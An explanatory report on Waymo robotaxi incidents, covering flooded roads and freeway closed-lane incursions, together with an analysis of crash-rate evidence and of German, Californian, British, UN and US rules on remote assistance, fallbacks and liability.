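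A car at 40 mph that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 49 metres, so speed alone wouldn't have prevented the car from stopping in time if it had detected the water from further away. The car may not have been able to determine the depth, which is difficult to judge from the surface. Slowing down is reasonable if the car uses the extra time to collect more information, but driving in is still wrong if the water turns out to be deep, even at low speed.

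This failure resembles the Cruise crash more than the closed lanes, because the software detected that something was wrong and then chose a bad response. Better detection alone would not fix it. The car would need a rule against entering water without good evidence that the water is shallow. That rule would also make cars stop for harmless puddles, and each unnecessary stop on a fast road creates a risk.

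Waymo first responded on the day of the incident by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles. These restrictions narrow the operational design domain (ODD) instead of improving how the cars handle floods, and they depend on predicting where water will collect. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The predictions were still imperfect in the November storm, when cars were stranded.

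### Less time and nowhere to stop

On a city street, a car that is unsure about a row of cones can often wait for advice. On a freeway, a car travelling at 29 m/s (about 65 mph) that recognises a possible closure 150 metres ahead will reach the cones in about 5 seconds.

Slowing down gains little time. If the car braked gently, at 2 m/s², it would reach the cones only 1.5 seconds later than if it had not braked, and it would still be travelling at about 15 m/s. By then, a vehicle following 45 metres behind at a constant 29 m/s would have caught up with it.

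Stopping in a live lane gives a remote agent time to answer but puts the car in danger. Suppose a truck hides the stopped car from a driver behind it, then changes lanes when that driver is 60 metres from the car. At 29 m/s (65 mph), the driver would reach the car in 2.1 seconds without braking. Even if the driver reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 8 m/s², they would hit the car at about 24 mph. The car therefore has to make the first decision itself, and the safest choice is usually to stay with the traffic in the open lanes.

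Once the car is inside a closure, there is normally no fast traffic behind it, so it can slow down sharply and contact a remote agent. Driving on at speed is especially dangerous because workers may be on foot nearby. Getting the car out is harder for the agent, because the car may have to merge from a near standstill into fast traffic. Waiting for the road crew may be safer, provided the car isn't blocking them.

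### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, and said it had taken public feedback seriously. It described the November recalls to Engadget as "standard steps" in refining its technology. It also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in its miles without a human driver. In June, it had claimed a 13-fold reduction, or about 92%, in crashes causing serious injury or death, and a total of more than 170 million autonomous miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

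Some independent evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving, which makes up nearly all the miles. If they are right, replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars on the same roads would prevent many injuries. The figures are much weaker evidence about how the cars handle closed lanes, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, which slightly improves the crash rate.

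The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the incursions were safe. If each of the 11 incursions in October and November had independently carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no collisions, so the record can't rule out a risk that high. The true risk is probably much lower, but 11 cases are too few to establish that.

Waymo's cars make more than half a million trips a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days come to roughly one in 260,000 trips. Most of those trips never involve a closed freeway lane, however, and the June filing counts the incursions but not the closures that cars handled correctly. To illustrate with invented figures, the error rate would be about 0.1% if the cars had handled 10,000 closures correctly in that time, and about 5% if they had handled only 200. Judging whether the incidents were isolated would require the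 actual error rate and the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes.

Crash rates also don't show how mistakes cluster. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day in May, and three entered the US 101 closure in November. Cars with the same software tend to misread the same scene in the same way, so at a confusing closure, several cars can make the same mistake near the same road crew.

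### After the first remedy

The second series of incidents came after every driverless car had received the June software. Waymo recorded 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. We can't tell from these totals whether the remedy reduced the error rate, because we don't know how many closures the cars met in each period. The fleet had grown, freeway service had expanded to Austin, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Even if the rate fell sharply, the remaining incursions were too many for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

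According to Tiền Phong, Waymo next changed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered a work zone on 9 November. Waymo then added restrictions, which applied to the whole fleet by 11 November. Keeping every driverless car off the freeway prevents these incidents, but it also means giving up the freeway service.

The school bus violations also continued after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. In both cases, the software needed to put another rule ahead of a normal goal, such as clearing the road or avoiding a nearby hazard. Engineers can correct that priority for school buses without changing it for work zones, so the same mistake can recur in other situations that nobody has corrected.

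Hogan expects robotaxis to improve "recall by recall", as people learn from experience, but his own examples suggest that the list of exceptions could be long. The person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer, or an officer may direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next exception will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If a company has recorded 100 exceptions, and 20 of them are the only example of their kind (invented figures), about one in five future exceptions will be of a new kind, which fixing all the known kinds would not prevent.

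Fixing exceptions one at a time works better when they are common, because engineers have many examples to learn from and can soon measure whether a fix has worked. TNW argues that freeway work zones are common, since they appear on American roads every day, and that a service unable to detect them wasn't ready for freeways. The failure of the June remedy is therefore more worrying than a failure to handle a rare event would be. It also suggests that "work zone" covers too many situations to treat as one kind of exception. Crews and police can close a lane with cones, signs, parked trucks or moving patrol cars, and a fix tested on one arrangement may fail on another.

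A more general fix would have the car respond to any doubt about whether a lane is open. For example, the car could stay where it is rather than enter an unexpectedly empty lane beside heavy traffic. The June rule was a step in this direction, but it slowed the car only when the software already suspected a work zone. A broader rule would catch more closures but also cause more false alarms, including cars avoiding lanes that are open.

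The DMV's conditions for returning to freeways go beyond the two incidents it cited. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. To establish by testing, with 95% confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any. Those closures would also have to be as varied as the ones the cars will meet in service.

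## What the law requires of remote operators and fallbacks

A November 2026 order kept Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways but left them on city streets. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted that April allow such targeted restrictions. Germany has had a law for driverless cars since 2021. Both California's rules and the German law let a remote person help a stuck car. German law gives that person a formal power to approve what the car does next, while California's rules leave the decision largely to the company and its software.

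### Germany: the car stops and proposes a way on

The German act took effect on 28 July 2021 and the ordinance with the details on 1 July 2022, according to the transport ministry's draft on remote driving, *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (BMDV, 2024). Driverless cars may operate in areas that the authorities have approved for them. However, *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, from the law firm Luther, explains that a natural person must act as "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene.

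The German act adds a fallback trigger that covers a working car stopped by a mattress, unlike either of the two triggers in J3016, the engineering standard. In the wording quoted by Fischer (2025), the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. It must then propose manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and send the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve one.

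The German definition of a minimal risk condition is stricter than J3016's "stable, stopped condition". The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) requires the car to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights.

The car, not the supervisor, steers through the approved manoeuvre. Under the act, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre set by the supervisor if it would endanger people. The act also requires a stable, protected radio link, and the car must go into a minimal risk condition if the link fails. The act sets no numerical limit on the link's delay or the supervisor's response time. A separate ordinance treats a person who steers a car from outside the vehicle as its driver.

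The digital industry association Bitkom objected in its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) that the draft ordinance required a completed technical or academic qualification even from staff who only assist the supervisor. It argued that this would make hiring harder without making the cars safer. The Austin school bus case gives that argument some support, since an engineering qualification would hardly help an agent see whether a bus's lights are flashing, though it might help more when a car reports a fault.

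The German procedure also relies on the car detecting that it is about to break a rule, so the duty to stop first does little if the car misjudges what the law requires. A car can usually detect that it is about to cross a solid line. But the Waymo car in Austin could not determine whether the rule about school buses applied, and the cars on the freeways drove into closed lanes without treating them as closed.

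### California: staff, phone lines and police notices

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant may advise the car, give it a new goal, or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. Assistants need a valid driver's licence, and the company must train and certify them for each type of request they answer. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the original proposal would have required permits for both. The rules don't say that an assistant's licence must be American, and they require companies to record where each licence was issued, so they don't clearly rule out Waymo's agents in the Philippines. California DMV's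 *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff rules to commercial services.

Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise the car, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. In a crash like Cruise's, they would have only seconds to act.

The firmest time limits concern emergency workers and the police. The table gives the limits in the testing article.

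| Duty of the company | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Connect an emergency worker who uses the car's voice link | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Tell the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after an official's message | 1 July 2026 |
| Give officials what they need to start sending such messages | 30 business days after they give notice | 1 July 2026 |
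| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | 1 July 2026 |
| Report immobilised cars | Monthly | 120 days after the rules took effect |

If the rules took effect when they were approved on 28 April, the reporting duty began on 26 August. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's requirements, which the new rules leave unchanged.

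The 30-second limit addresses one clear failure during the San Francisco power cut, when dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo, mostly on hold. If Waymo had answered every call within 30 seconds, they would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total. But the limit applies only to answering the phone, and the article sets no deadline for moving the car. The two-minute limit likewise applies only to sending the order. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so it could reach a nearby fire before the order goes out.

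A fire crew must get an answer within 30 seconds, but the law sets no time limit for answering the car's own request for help. A robotaxi at a dark junction in front of that crew may therefore wait as long as the company's queue lasts.

*Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that police can now cite a company for a moving violation when nobody is in the car. The section of the law on these notices sets no fine, but the DMV can use the information to restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or permitted road types, or to require a person in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", and it must lift them once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

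### The solid line under both laws

Suppose a car has stopped in front of an object its software can't identify. The oncoming lane is empty, but a solid line separates it from the car's lane.

In Germany, a car that would have to break a traffic rule to continue, for example by crossing a solid line, stays in a minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on. It proposes the manoeuvre and sends its data to the technical supervisor, who may approve it if it doesn't endanger anyone. The approval must cover at least some breaches of traffic rules, because otherwise the procedure could rarely get a car moving again. If an oncoming vehicle then appears, the car must not drive into its path, even with approval.

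California has no equivalent step. Its definition of a fallback copies J3016's two triggers, so this stop may not legally count as one. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, the company certifies that its system obeys traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users, so the software must determine whether crossing is necessary for safety. The exception plausibly applies if the car has stopped just beyond a blind bend with traffic approaching from behind. It probably doesn't apply on a quiet street where crossing would only shorten the wait.

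In California, a remote assistant may advise the car to cross, but the definition of the job doesn't let an assistant waive a traffic rule. A permitted remote driver could steer the car across but would have to follow the same rule as any other driver. The case is simplest when a police officer at the scene waves the car past, because remote staff must be able to make the car move as an emergency official directs.

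The German arrangement makes it clearer who decides, and a person must look at the scene before the car breaks a rule. It is also slower and needs a supervisor for every such obstacle, even a parked van with an empty road beside it. California's is quicker, but a company can interpret "necessary to enhance safety" very broadly, and the DMV may learn of that interpretation only after an officer has written a notice.

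### Who answers for the crossing

Suppose the car crosses the line and hits a motorcyclist whom neither the software nor the remote person noticed.

In Germany, the motorcyclist can claim from the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, without proving fault. This strict liability is much older than driverless cars. The outline of a 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service lists the technical supervisor as a new party who can be held liable and describes a shift of liability towards manufacturers. A supervisor who approved the crossing without looking at the images could be liable for negligence. If the car had sent a picture that hid the motorcyclist, a claim against the manufacturer would be more likely.

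Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the act puts most duties on the keeper, and that a private owner could hardly meet them. This is less of a problem for a robotaxi company. Placing the duties on the keeper also means that an injured person can claim from the keeper without first finding out whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake.

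California's rules leave liability to the general law instead of dividing the blame in this way. They require a company to show that it can pay court judgments for injuries and damage caused by its cars, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The assistant must be the company's employee, contractor or designee, so a court could probably hold the company responsible for bad advice. The motorcyclist might still have to prove negligence or a defect, and would need the company's logs to do so.

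### Britain, the UN and Congress

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for the driving to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer. For journeys with nobody in the car able to take over, it adds a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems. These two organisations, rather than the individual remote worker, would therefore be the first to be held responsible for handling a blocked lane. Most of the act still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026.

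The UN rules for automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, consist of two texts, one for countries where authorities approve each vehicle type before sale, as in Europe, and one for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States. Countries have six months to object to the first text before it can take effect, so it will apply from early 2027 at the earliest. The second has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Both rely mainly on a safety case, which is the company's argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe, rather than on fixed numbers for remote staff.

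In the United States, the main federal proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, and it would require national safety standards by September 2027, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would override state restrictions. It would also create a national safety database and stop states from demanding crash reports that the database already covers, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). This would conflict with California's rules, which require companies to keep filing the current federal crash reports with the state even if the federal government abolishes them.

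In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep driverless cars from hindering emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### Fixed ratios or required results

A legislator worried about another power cut like San Francisco's could require a minimum number of remote agents per car. Inspectors can easily check a ratio, and companies can't dispute whether they have met it. But the right ratio depends on how often cars need help and how long agents take to handle each request. In the earlier example of 900 cars, a rule of one agent for every 40 cars would require 23 agents, more than are needed on an ordinary day but far fewer than the 100 needed in the power cut. A company whose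 cars needed help less often would also still have to provide the same number of agents per car.

California instead makes companies describe how they decide the number of agents. This is flexible, but it sets no standard that a company could fail to meet. A stronger rule would require a specific result, such as 95% of cars blocking a lane getting an answer within 30 seconds, even when a third of a city loses power. The company could meet it with more staff, shared answers or fewer requests, and would have to prove in a drill that it can.

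A speed target can also do harm. The agent in Austin gave a wrong answer, and pressure to answer faster would make such mistakes more likely. A company could also meet the target by having its cars ask for help only when the answer is easy. Any speed target therefore needs an accuracy check, such as an independent review of a random sample of answers.

A fixed limit on network delay makes sense for remote driving but would do little for advice to a stopped car. For advice, a rule that old answers expire would be more useful. California requires companies to state their average and maximum delays and to show that their operations are robust at those delays. This seems sensible for both remote driving and advice, provided the DMV rejects weak evidence.

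In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom argues against fixed rules in general. It calls Germany's requirement of a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate because the cars constantly run their own diagnostics. That argument is fair for worn brakes but weaker for the failures in San Francisco and Austin, because a diagnostic system inside the car can't measure the queue at a remote centre or detect that an agent has misread a bus.

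### Intervention rates and trade secrets

California's rules give regulators more information than Senator Markey got from the seven companies, which all withheld how often their vehicles request remote help. A company's safety case must cover what triggers a request, the response times and the network delays. The company may redact confidential business information from the public version, but it must justify each redaction.

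The DMV's experience supports the companies' argument that raw counts mislead. California used to require a report whenever a test car left autonomous mode. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. They mixed precautionary and routine interventions with real failures. Publishing requests for advice could mislead in the same way. Worse, it could encourage a company to make its cars request advice less often in uncertain situations.

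But the DMV replaced the old reports with narrower ones. Companies must now report failures in which a test driver had to take over, and every immobilised driverless car. The second report covers how long the car stood, who moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. It would have revealed much about the power cut but would still miss a lot, because the definition of an immobilised car depends on manual intervention. In San Francisco, more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so most of them probably wouldn't count.

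Mullin said that the federal SELF DRIVE Act would add no meaningful data requirements beyond the collision reports that regulators already collect, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*. He also wanted the bill to specify that reported miles must be driven on public roads, so that companies couldn't include miles from test tracks.

Companies have the strongest claim to trade secrecy over the contents of requests, which could show competitors where the software performs poorly. Their claim is weaker for totals. A request rate would reveal something about labour costs, but competitors can already estimate much of that from the number of agents on duty and the miles driven, both of which Waymo has published. The share of answers that later proved wrong and the longest waits in a live lane would reveal even less about the software.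 A company would also find it harder to improve these figures by making its cars request help less often than they should, as long as it also reported the violations and crashes that happened when a car didn't request help.
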